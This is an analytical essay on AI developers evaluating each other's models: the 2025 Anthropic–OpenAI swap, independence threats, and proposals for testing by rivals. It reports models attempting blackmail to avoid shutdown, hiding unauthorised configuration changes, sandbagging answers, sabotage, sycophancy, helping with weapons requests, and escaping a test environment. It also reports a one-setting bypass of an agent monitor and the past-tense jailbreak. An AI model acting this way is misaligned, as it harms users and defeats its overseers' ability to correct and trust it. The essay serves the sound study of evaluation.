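# Reciprocity and independence when AI developers evaluate each other's systems

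## What mutual evaluation is and what independence means

In mutual evaluation, two or more developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test each other's models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI, American companies that compete for many of the same customers, did this in 2025, and in 2026 several industry leaders proposed making the practice routine. Critics doubt that a company can be independent when it reports on a rival that has written, or will write, a report on it.

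A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Some evaluations run almost without people. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by having another language model mark them. Other evaluations need more staff. For *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes gave the model sets of questions, tested it as an agent (a model that takes a series of steps with software tools) and had scientists probe it by hand.

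The results of that exercise depended a good deal on the testers. o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks in the British institute's own set, against 46% for the best comparison model. Some of that gap may be noise, but the two results rank o1 differently against its competitors. The model also had trouble using tools, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors, and they warned that a better-adapted version might score higher still. Because an evaluation is partly a search for what a model can do, a tester who searches less hard will report less, even if everything in the report is true.

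### Who tests models, and with what access

The developer's own staff do most of the testing. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), internal teams usually assess first whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may check that work, repeat it by other methods or lend expertise that the company lacks. The Forum, which is the developers' own association, says outside assessment complements internal testing and does not replace it.

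An outside evaluator can be a government institute, a third-party evaluator or a rival developer. The international network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Third-party evaluators are neither the developer nor a developer of competing models. METR, a non-profit research group, appears most often below. Some third-party evaluators accept money from the companies they assess, and others refuse it. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its assessors and that some decline.

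What an evaluator can find depends heavily on access. Most outsiders reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which their software sends inputs to a model on the developer's computers and receives its outputs. They never hold the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

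- With black-box access the evaluator sees only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the internals fully and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

Outside evaluators usually get black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. The British institute and Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version they test also matters. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which can hide what it is able to do, so developers sometimes give evaluators a variant with fewer safeguards.

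A deeper form of access appeared in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access much like an employee's. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. No test through an API would have exposed one of the flaws found. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another third-party evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators still could not query the model involved.

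A rival ordinarily has much less access, roughly what a paying customer has. The Forum's members share information about threats and vulnerabilities but not unreleased models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Embedded access between competitors is harder to imagine, because evaluators on site come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. A company that can tolerate that risk with a non-profit may well refuse it with a competitor.

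### Swaps, rings and pools

In the simplest mutual evaluation, developer A tests B's model and B tests A's, either at the same time or in turn. The order matters because, if A goes first, B reads A's report before writing its own, and A writes knowing that B will. If they work at the same time and neither sees the other's findings until both reports are final, neither can respond to the other's report until the next round, if there is one.

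A ring needs at least three companies. A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A, so no company tests its own tester. If A writes a harsh report on B, B cannot respond with a harsh report on A, because B reports on C. A weaker pressure to be lenient remains, since all three companies may prefer that reports stay mild and each can see who writes a harsh one.

In a pool, a central body decides who tests whom. Members no longer choose their evaluators, and the body can change the pairings from round to round. How well this separates a company from its tester depends on the size of the pool. Suppose each member tests exactly one other and has exactly one tester. With three members there are only two possible assignments, and both are rings. With four there are nine, three of which consist of two swaps, so a random draw would put every member in a swap one time in three. The body could forbid swaps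 within a round. It would be harder to stop A from testing B one year and B from testing A the next, particularly when only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have had to define independence carefully because investors rely on audits that the audited company pays for. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) issues the profession's international code of ethics. The code does not bind AI developers, but its vocabulary fits their case well.

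The code distinguishes independence in fact, which it calls "independence of mind", from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact when it can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise its professional judgement. It is independent in appearance when it avoids circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that its integrity or objectivity had been compromised. This hypothetical third party weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or should know, and has enough knowledge and experience to judge them impartially.

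An evaluator can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. Scrupulous engineers at one AI company might report on a rival exactly as they would on a stranger, and still not appear independent because of what their employer stands to lose. An evaluator with an undisclosed stake can appear independent without being so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold equity in the leading AI companies, and recommends that lead auditors hold none directly in the company they audit. Outsiders can't inspect an evaluator's state of mind, so rules about independence mostly have to address the evaluator's circumstances.

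IESBA sorts those circumstances into five threats. Each is given here with an example involving two AI developers, A and B.

- Self-interest is the threat that a "financial or other interest" will wrongly influence the evaluator: A plays down a fault in B's model because B is due to report on A's model next month.
- Self-review is the threat that an evaluator will not properly judge earlier work of its own on which it now relies: A advised B on a safeguard against cyberattacks last year and now has to test whether the safeguard works.
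- Advocacy is the threat that an evaluator will promote the other party's position until its objectivity suffers: A has told legislators that B's models need no outside inspection, and then finds a fault that would sink the argument.
- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make an evaluator too sympathetic or too accepting: the same two teams have tested each other's models for years, and A's engineers have come to take B's explanations on trust.
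- Intimidation is the threat that real or perceived pressure will deter an evaluator from acting objectively: B hints that a harsh report will cost A its access to B's models.

Under the code, a threat is a reason for action, not proof of bias. An accountant who finds a threat above an acceptable level must remove the circumstance that creates it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. Mutual evaluation fits awkwardly into this scheme because the exchange itself creates the threat, so removing the cause means giving up the arrangement. Its defenders therefore have to rely on safeguards. A later section covers accountants' own rules on reviewing one another, which are surprisingly strict about reciprocal reviews.

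### Why reciprocity is a separate problem from payment

Most discussion of evaluators' independence in AI has been about money and control, with good reason. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms of most outside evaluation. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require assessors to submit their work for its approval before publishing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.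 Both companies also choose their evaluators. Mutual evaluation should therefore be compared with third-party evaluation as it exists, which falls short of full independence.

There are known ways to limit the influence of payment on evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that payment should not depend on the results, and OpenAI's stated policy is the same. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* goes further by proposing that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would make an evaluator less dependent on any one client.

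None of this addresses reciprocity, which means treating another party as it has treated you, or as you expect it to treat you. No money changes hands when two developers evaluate each other, but each can reward or punish the other through its next report. Suppose that A has found a serious fault in B's model. Let *g* be what A gains by publishing the fault in full, *L* the harm a harsh report from B would do to A, and *r* how much publishing raises the probability of that report. If A considered only its own interest, it would publish when *g* is greater than *r* × *L*. Paying A a fee that does not depend on what it reports would not change this comparison, because A would receive the same amount whether or not it published.

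The quantity that matters is *r*, which falls to zero if B's report is already final and the two companies will never test each other again. It is large if B has yet to write its report, or if another round is coming and B is known to retaliate. B can retaliate without inventing findings, by running more tests on A's model, trying harder to get round the safeguards, or putting an ambiguous result in the summary instead of an appendix. The companies can also go easy on each other without an agreement, since each can work out how the other might respond to a harsh report. A third-party evaluator like METR faces pressures too, including the possible loss of a contract or access, but it sells no model that OpenAI could mark down in return.

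If A and B are rivals, *g* may include the pleasure and profit A gets from damaging a competitor. A might then exaggerate B's faults, though fear of reprisal would restrain it. There is no particular reason to expect these two pressures to cancel out, and a reader of the finished report usually cannot tell which was stronger.

### Three positions

Some hold that rivals are the best testers available because they have the skill and the motive to find faults. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds competing models, said in an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez that "competitors can keep each other honest" if they get a week or two of early access to new models. Others argue that a reciprocal evaluator is not independent, however skilled it is, and that the work belongs to third parties with no models of their own at stake. A third group wants an industry body to stand between the companies.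 *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026, modeled on the American Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

Some of the disagreement is about skill. Musk doubts that a government official without deep technical understanding could know whether a model is fit for release. If that is true of most outsiders, an expert with a conflict of interest may be more useful than an impartial novice. This argument is much weaker if institutes and third parties can test as well as rivals once they have the same access. Another question is whether people who evaluate each other are more lenient as a result, and by how much. Evidence on that comes mainly from outside AI. Even if developers evaluate each other honestly, that may not be enough when the public has to rely on the report, because the evaluators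 must also appear independent.

The independence of a proposed industry body depends on who would control it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to set one up on their own, without government oversight. Such a body could take the choice of tester away from the company being tested, but its founders would still be the companies whose models most need testing.

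## What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 and negotiated in 2026

In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the swap as the first major exercise of its kind between AI laboratories. The swap is some of the most direct evidence available on how developers behave when they evaluate each other, though one swap is a very small sample. In 2026 the companies discussed a binding agreement to test each other again.

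### How the swap worked

Each company chose which tests to run on the other's models. Both mostly used their existing internal evaluations, and both ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two Claude models can run with or without reasoning.

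Customers could already use all six models. OpenAI used Claude through the public API, so it had black-box access, although it could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted from it. Both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards, which are protections that a developer places around a model rather than trains into it. The models still had their trained-in refusals, and several tests were attempts to get past them.

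OpenAI wanted to learn what troubling things the models might attempt. It did not try to estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use, or carry out full threat modelling, which would trace how a fault could lead to actual harm. Even if it had found no problems, the results would therefore have provided little evidence of whether a model could, for example, give substantial help with a biological weapon.

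Each company must have had the other's findings before it published its own report, although Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls the two assessments "simultaneous". OpenAI devoted part of its report to what it had learned from Anthropic's tests, and according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's findings had taught it about the limits of its own models. OpenAI did not disclose when the companies exchanged results, or whether either asked the other for changes. If all the scores were final before the exchange, the companies could have changed only wording and emphasis in response; otherwise, either could also have added or dropped a test.

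### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI ran eight evaluations, and Claude came out of them rather well.

| Evaluation | What the model had to do | How Claude compared with OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a password in its hidden instructions secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Phrase protection | Do the same under harder attacks | Level with o3 and o4-mini, or slightly ahead |
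| Conflicting instructions | Obey the operator while a user pushes the other way | Ahead, with o3 close behind |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Refuse 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways | Slightly behind o3 and o4-mini, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Maths tutor | Guide a student without giving away the answer | Sonnet 4 without reasoning was among the best; Opus 4 with reasoning was far behind it |
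| Facts about people | Answer from memory or decline | Very few false answers, but many more refusals; GPT-4o did best overall |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions without browsing | Fewer false answers and fewer correct ones |
| Scheming | Stay honest in 13 simulated jobs that reward deceit | Almost no difference between the companies; Sonnet 4 and o3 did best |

On StrongREJECT, Claude scored a little lower than o3 and o4-mini. Another AI model graded the answers, and the main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one example, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities wanted a professional way to turn them away. The grader counted Sonnet 4's blunt refusal as a success but Opus 4's response as a failure,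 although Opus 4 had listed lawful screening criteria with a reminder to apply them equally to everyone. These errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, which tended to redirect requests where others refused outright.

Claude was vulnerable to the "past tense" trick, in which the user asks how people used to do something harmful. Both Claude models answered a question about the most effective ways to promote racism once OpenAI had rephrased it in the past tense. o3 and o4-mini resisted that question, but the trick worked on o4-mini when the subject was deceiving a health inspector.

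OpenAI reported that Claude refused to answer as much as 70% of the time on the two tests of factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each declined about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Of the music questions they answered, Opus 4 got half right and Sonnet 4 got a quarter right.

Whether the Claude models' frequent refusals count as a fault depends on the scoring. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones on SimpleQA. To take an invented example, a model that answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong has the same ratio as one that declines 70 of them and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. OpenAI's stated rule that declining is better than answering wrongly favours the second model. OpenAI still recommended "specific attention here in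 the future for Claude models", because a model that refuses so often is less useful. The tests barred browsing, and OpenAI noted that SimpleQA is almost trivial for current models when they can browse.

For the scheming tests, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research to build situations that tempt a model to deceive. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and then meets a problem that the tool would solve. In another, it has an impossible programming task and can either admit this or pretend to have finished. OpenAI ran each of the 13 situations 100 times per model. The average results did little to distinguish the companies' models. In the transcripts, o3 usually wrote openly that it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often did the same thing without using words associated with lying. This difference matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning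 to catch bad behaviour. In one run, Opus 4 got round a limit on computing resources and, when confronted, planned an explanation that would minimise "direct admission of unauthorized configuration changes".

All of these comparisons are skewed because the tests were developed largely against OpenAI's models. For the conflicting-instructions test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. SimpleQA used questions designed to be difficult for ChatGPT. Almost all of the scheming scenarios came from attempts to make OpenAI's smaller reasoning models fail. Attacks developed against one company's models may not work on another's, and Claude may have weaknesses that OpenAI never looked for. OpenAI, which knew its own models far better than it knew Claude, acknowledged much of this and warned readers against strict comparisons and sweeping claims.

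### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied less on fixed questions. An unofficial online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three methods and is the source of the figures here. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models, many of them long and strange. Staff also hand-built fictional situations in which a model could do harm, for instance by blackmailing someone or leaking documents. Finally, an automated investigator carried out 50 open-ended inquiries into each model, each about 100 turns long.

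Anthropic found no extreme misalignment (behaviour badly at odds with what a model's developers intend) in either company's models. It judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it measured. Its harshest findings concerned misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful projects, and gave detailed assistance with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. According to the unofficial summary of the report, these three models often needed little more than a direct request, whereas heise online described a good deal of repetition and flimsy pretexts, such as a claim to be doing research to prevent harm. Both accounts may be accurate, but for different conversations.

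Several other results were as bad for Anthropic's models as for OpenAI's, or worse. Every model was sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In the most worrying cases, a model first pushed back against a simulated user's delusions and later began to endorse them. This happened most often with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. All the models would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Opus 4 was slightly more likely than the other models to report its simulated employer for large-scale crime. Claude models were also the most successful at subtle sabotage in a set of tests called SHADE-Arena, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to their being more capable agents in general. After adjusting for general ability, it found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage.

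Press coverage oversimplified some of these results. The technology site VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), and general chat models open to misuse. That fits OpenAI's StrongREJECT results but fits Anthropic's misuse results poorly, since o4-mini was one of the three models that helped too readily. OpenAI also found cases in which Claude did better with its reasoning turned off.

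Anthropic's tests were also biased, mostly against OpenAI's models. Claude models summarised and scored much of the material, which could have favoured models that behave like Claude. Most of the tests used a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommended way of using its API, which may have made o3 and o4-mini perform worse. Some tests also required prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there, but OpenAI's API does not offer this to outsiders.

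The two reports differ most sharply on refusals. OpenAI found that Claude refused far too often. Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme edge cases, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both findings could be honest, because OpenAI asked for obscure facts while Anthropic looked at refusals of unusual but acceptable requests. A company that chooses its own tests will tend to test for problems it has already worked on, and its own models are likely to do better on those tests.

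### Criticism, praise and excuses

OpenAI's results offer a limited check for leniency. On its eight evaluations, Claude tied or led on the first three in the table, trailed on StrongREJECT, where OpenAI attributed most of the gap to the grader, and had mixed results on the other four. OpenAI's clearest criticism was that Claude refused too many factual questions, which is more a problem of usefulness than danger. The finding about Opus 4's evasive reasoning is arguably more serious, but it appears only in the detailed results, not in the opening summary. That placement could be a subtle form of leniency, but it is also what a careful tester would do with an impression formed from a handful of transcripts. OpenAI also published equally embarrassing transcripts from o3, including one in which the model decided to answer questions wrongly on purpose.

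OpenAI also left its models' higher scores on the tutor test out of the main comparison to keep it fair, although it mentioned them in the text. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75.

OpenAI's report is most generous about OpenAI's own work. It mentions GPT-5 at least seven times, usually as evidence that the company had already reduced some problem. GPT-5 had launched in early August, and Anthropic had not tested it in the swap. OpenAI also softened Anthropic's harshest finding, which was that OpenAI's models had given detailed help with biological weapons and terrorism. It wrote that these evaluations "broadly align with our own efforts to reduce disallowed content", and its examples of such content were hate speech and illicit advice. Someone who read only OpenAI's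 report would have had little idea how serious the finding was. Anthropic did not soften the finding in its own report, which is a good argument for publishing both reports in full, as the two companies did.

Anthropic rated one of OpenAI's models above its own flagship. It also published unflattering findings on misuse, while pointing out where its methods might have been unfair to OpenAI. It was "not acutely concerned" about the worst kinds of misalignment in any model it had tested, but it remained somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. Each company praised the other's contribution, and OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers and hoped that laboratories would go on holding each other accountable.

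Reciprocity does not seem to have silenced either company, because each published faults that the other would have preferred to keep quiet. Neither report reads like an attack on a competitor, although both companies had plenty of material for one.

The swap provides little other evidence of whether the companies were lenient with each other. Measuring leniency would require knowing what each company found and left out, or what it would have written about a developer that was not testing it in return. An outside body could have run the same evaluations on the same models and compared its conclusions with the published ones, or read the full test records. Without such a check, a mild report could mean that the tester was lenient, the model was safe or the attack didn't suit the model.

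The swap was also an easy case for frankness, because a harsh reply could probably do only modest harm (*L* in the previous section's comparison). The models were already on sale, no release depended on the results, and OpenAI had replaced its flagship before the reports came out. Frankness under those conditions is weak evidence of what either company would write three days before the launch of a rival's most important product, knowing that its own launch came next.

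### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Between the tests and the reports, the two companies had a separate dispute. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access on Tuesday, 29 July 2025, according to a WIRED article of 1 August excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using the company's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

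*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's position that it had used its access to Claude for benchmarking and safety improvements, as is standard in the industry. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

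Reports attribute the dispute to Anthropic's commercial terms, not to the safety swap. OpenAI's report, published four weeks after the cut-off, does not mention it. The episode still bears on mutual evaluation, partly because a safety test and a piece of product research can consist of exactly the same queries. A developer that asks Claude a thousand hard questions learns both where Claude is unsafe and where it is better than the developer's own model. Anthropic has promised to keep access open for safety work, but Anthropic would decide which queries count as safety work, and that is hard to tell from the outside.

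The other reason is that the company under test controlled the tester's access, which raises an intimidation threat, in the terms of the accountants' code. OpenAI finished its report in the weeks after it lost ordinary access to Anthropic's models, and any future access depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Nothing suggests that this changed the report, but an outsider would have had fair reason to wonder whether it did. Independence in appearance requires avoiding such reasons for doubt.

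### The agreement discussed in 2026

The 2025 swap was a pilot. In 2026 the companies considered a firmer arrangement, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese account of that article, lists the main terms. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each would have had API access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Both agreed not to retain the other's data from the tests.

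These terms are modest. They exclude unreleased models, so testers could not find faults before the public was exposed to them, which is a major reason for outside testing. The ban on keeping data protects trade secrets, but it might also make a disputed finding harder to check later, depending on what counts as the other company's data. The terms reported in the press do not cover the matters most important to an evaluator's independence: who would choose the tests, whether the companies would relax any safeguards, and who could delay or edit a report.

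A developer can test a rival's released models without a contract, and Anthropic does so regularly. In a study published in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) put models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI through the same simulations as its own, and described cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. It presented the study as its own research, not as an exchange. A contract could still have given each company a secure right to test, which OpenAI lacked in July 2025, and could have required both to continue when the results became unwelcome.

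The agreement's fate is uncertain. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that it had reached the contracting stage before "the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". The evidence for this is thin, because the article appeared on an investment site and the quoted words come from a programme called The AI Daily Brief, which was itself summarising other reporting. The subheading refers to "the reason it collapsed", but the article contains only conjecture about that reason.

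Some of the conjecture is still plausible. Ehsan suggests that a rival with privileged access would learn where a model breaks and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. But the reported terms offered little beyond what a paying customer already has, so they fit his argument about liability better. A written warning from a competitor would show that a company knew of a danger and sold the model anyway, and lawyers could use it in court. Yet both companies had published such warnings about each other in August 2025. A binding contract might have produced many more, and about newer models, but nobody outside the talks can say whether that worried either side.

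The talks took place before the security incidents of summer 2026, which put both companies under pressure to show that they could control their models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the British institute. By mid-September OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). By then Musk had made his own proposal for testing by rivals, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so it would have a stake in both sides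 of any swap between them.

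## The case for testing by rivals

Elon Musk made the best-known case for testing by rivals in 2026. He made it first in an interview with *The Economist* in July, then by video on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in July he proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give each other a week or two with new models before release. Government would act only if someone had flagged a problem and the company was not working on it.

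By September the proposed members were xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Musk had wanted Chinese developers to take part from the start. In July he suggested that the companies report risks to the authorities in both Washington and Beijing, according to IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题，愿与OpenAI奥尔特曼“冰释前嫌* (2026).

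Each company already has what Musk calls a test harness, a set of tests for whether a model will help build biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. In The News International's *Elon Musk’s bold AI safety idea* (2026), he says that having everyone apply everyone else's harness is "probably the best thing we can do to ensure our safety". This could mean that developer A runs B's tests on A's own model, which would need no outside access but would leave A to grade the results, or that B runs the tests on A's model. Musk must have meant the second, since he asked for early API access and, as quoted in Abdullahi's *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan* (2026), wanted "competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm if they see concerns".

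If eight or nine companies all tested each other, there would be 28 or 36 swaps, and every new model would get seven or eight outside reports. One frank report could then expose a fault that the other testers had missed or played down. But the arrangement would be about as reciprocal as possible, because every company would report on the same companies that report on it.

Others in the industry had made similar arguments. When the 2025 swap ended, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the industry had to work out how to set standards for safety and collaboration despite the money at stake and the competition for staff and customers (*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zeff, 2025). He thought this mattered more now that millions of people used the models every day. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft praised cross-testing warmly in 2026.

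The companies on Musk's list were less obviously keen. Rubio-Licht notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun talks on their own industry body before the alarm of early September. In July, Fortune (2026) described the laboratories as wanting neutral, government-backed guidance, but on how to verify a slowdown in AI development rather than how to test a single model.

### Skill and computing power

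Musk's argument about skill starts from his doubt that either government officials or developers themselves can judge the developers' models. In the abridged transcript that 李 published in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he says that people who grade their own homework always miss something, and the accompanying article reports his comparison with an author who can no longer see the errors in a manuscript. He also worries about overfitting, where a developer keeps adjusting a model against the same tests until it passes them without becoming any safer. A rival's tests would be new to the model.

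In the 2025 swap, the two companies' tests found different faults, which supports part of the case for testing by rivals. It is less clear that either company learned of a danger it had missed.

Musk compared rivals with government officials, who are easier to criticize than third-party evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo Research's help with OpenAI's scheming tests suggest that third-party evaluators have plenty of skill. A developer could give them more access and time without involving a competitor.

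Rivals have a real but limited advantage in computing power. A model tested through an API runs on its own developer's machines, so the tester needs computing power mainly for the models that invent attacks and grade the answers. A large exercise can still require a lot of it. Anthropic's agents, for example, generated thousands of conversations in 2025. A rival can run such agents at cost. It can also attack with its own unreleased models, which may be stronger than anything a non-profit can buy. As AI systems take over more of the testing, this may become the best reason to involve rivals.

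Musk also suggested that the companies make their test tools open source. That would let institutes and non-profits run the same tests, which weakens the case for using rivals. It would also let every developer train its models to pass them, which is the overfitting he wants to avoid. Companies could prevent this by publishing the software and keeping the questions private, but then outsiders would again depend on the rival to run the test.

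### What a rival gains by finding faults

How much a test uncovers depends heavily on whether the tester wants to find faults. A developer that has spent months on a model has reasons to stop looking once it passes, while a competitor has reasons to continue because the other company may lose customers or delay its launch over a serious fault. This makes *g*, the tester's gain from publishing, large. A later section covers whether it outweighs the fear of a harsh report in return.

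One objection is that a rival who profits from finding faults may exaggerate them. Musk's proposal that xAI test OpenAI's next model illustrates the problem. He has fought OpenAI in court over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit company, and he argues with its chief executive, Sam Altman, on social media. At the September summit he said that Anthropic takes more care over safety than OpenAI does. He told *The Economist* that he could "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world", but readers of a damning report from xAI would still wonder whether it was exaggerated, even if it were entirely true.

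*Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested how competition affects reviewers, in a setting far from AI. In the experiment, 144 people played in groups of nine for 30 rounds. In each round, every player made a picture on a computer, submitted it to one of three exhibitions and scored other players' pictures. Three players reviewed each picture, and it was exhibited if its average score was high enough. In the non-competitive version, every exhibited picture earned the same sum. In the competitive version, the pictures in an exhibition shared a fixed prize, so each reviewer stood to gain when someone else's work was rejected.

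Competition made the reviewers harsher. They rejected more pictures, gave more unfair reviews and agreed with each other less. To check the reviewers' judgement, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from people online who had nothing to win. The stricter reviewing did not raise the average quality of the exhibited work, because the competing reviewers rejected more good pictures as well as more bad ones. One benefit of competition was that players made more varied and innovative pictures.

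This supports the claim that rivals won't simply approve each other's work, but it weakens the claim that they make the best judges, because the extra harshness came with no extra accuracy. How far the result applies to AI depends on what the tester is judging. The quality of a picture is largely a matter of taste, but other people can check whether a model wrote out the steps for making a nerve agent. I expect competition to distort that kind of finding much less than a judgement about how serious a fault is or how alarming the summary should sound.

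The usual reply to the charge of exaggeration is to make results reproducible. The tester hands over its prompts, settings, transcripts and scoring rules, and the developer or a third party runs the test again. This works well against invented or careless findings, but rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. If a model sabotages a piece of code in 1% of runs and the developer repeats the test 100 times, there is about a 37% chance that it will see no sabotage, and it could honestly report that it had failed to reproduce the fault. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how many runs count as a fair check. Some transcripts, such as those containing working instructions for a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish, so a government institute might have to check them in private. Rerunning a test can establish whether something happened and how often, but not how much it matters.

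A rival might also use its report to delay a launch. Musk's plan limits this fairly well, because it gives competitors a week or two and no veto. A developer that thinks a complaint is frivolous can release the model anyway and defend the decision in public.

### A written warning and the law

Musk's plan gives rivals no power to stop a release, so it relies on the threat of legal liability. If a company does not fix a problem, its competitors can announce that they think the model is unsafe, and he expects the resulting liability to be enormous. In many legal systems, whether a company is at fault for an injury depends partly on what it knew or should have known. A dated warning from an expert competitor, with the prompts attached, would make it hard for the company to plead ignorance after someone was hurt.

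Investors might react sooner than the courts. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), citing earlier reporting by Reuters, says that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $100 billion in a public share sale at a valuation of about $2 trillion. A warning that took 1% off that valuation would cost the owners $20 billion. The risk of such a loss could make a company fix a fault quickly, but it would also make a false or inflated warning very damaging and very tempting to a competitor.

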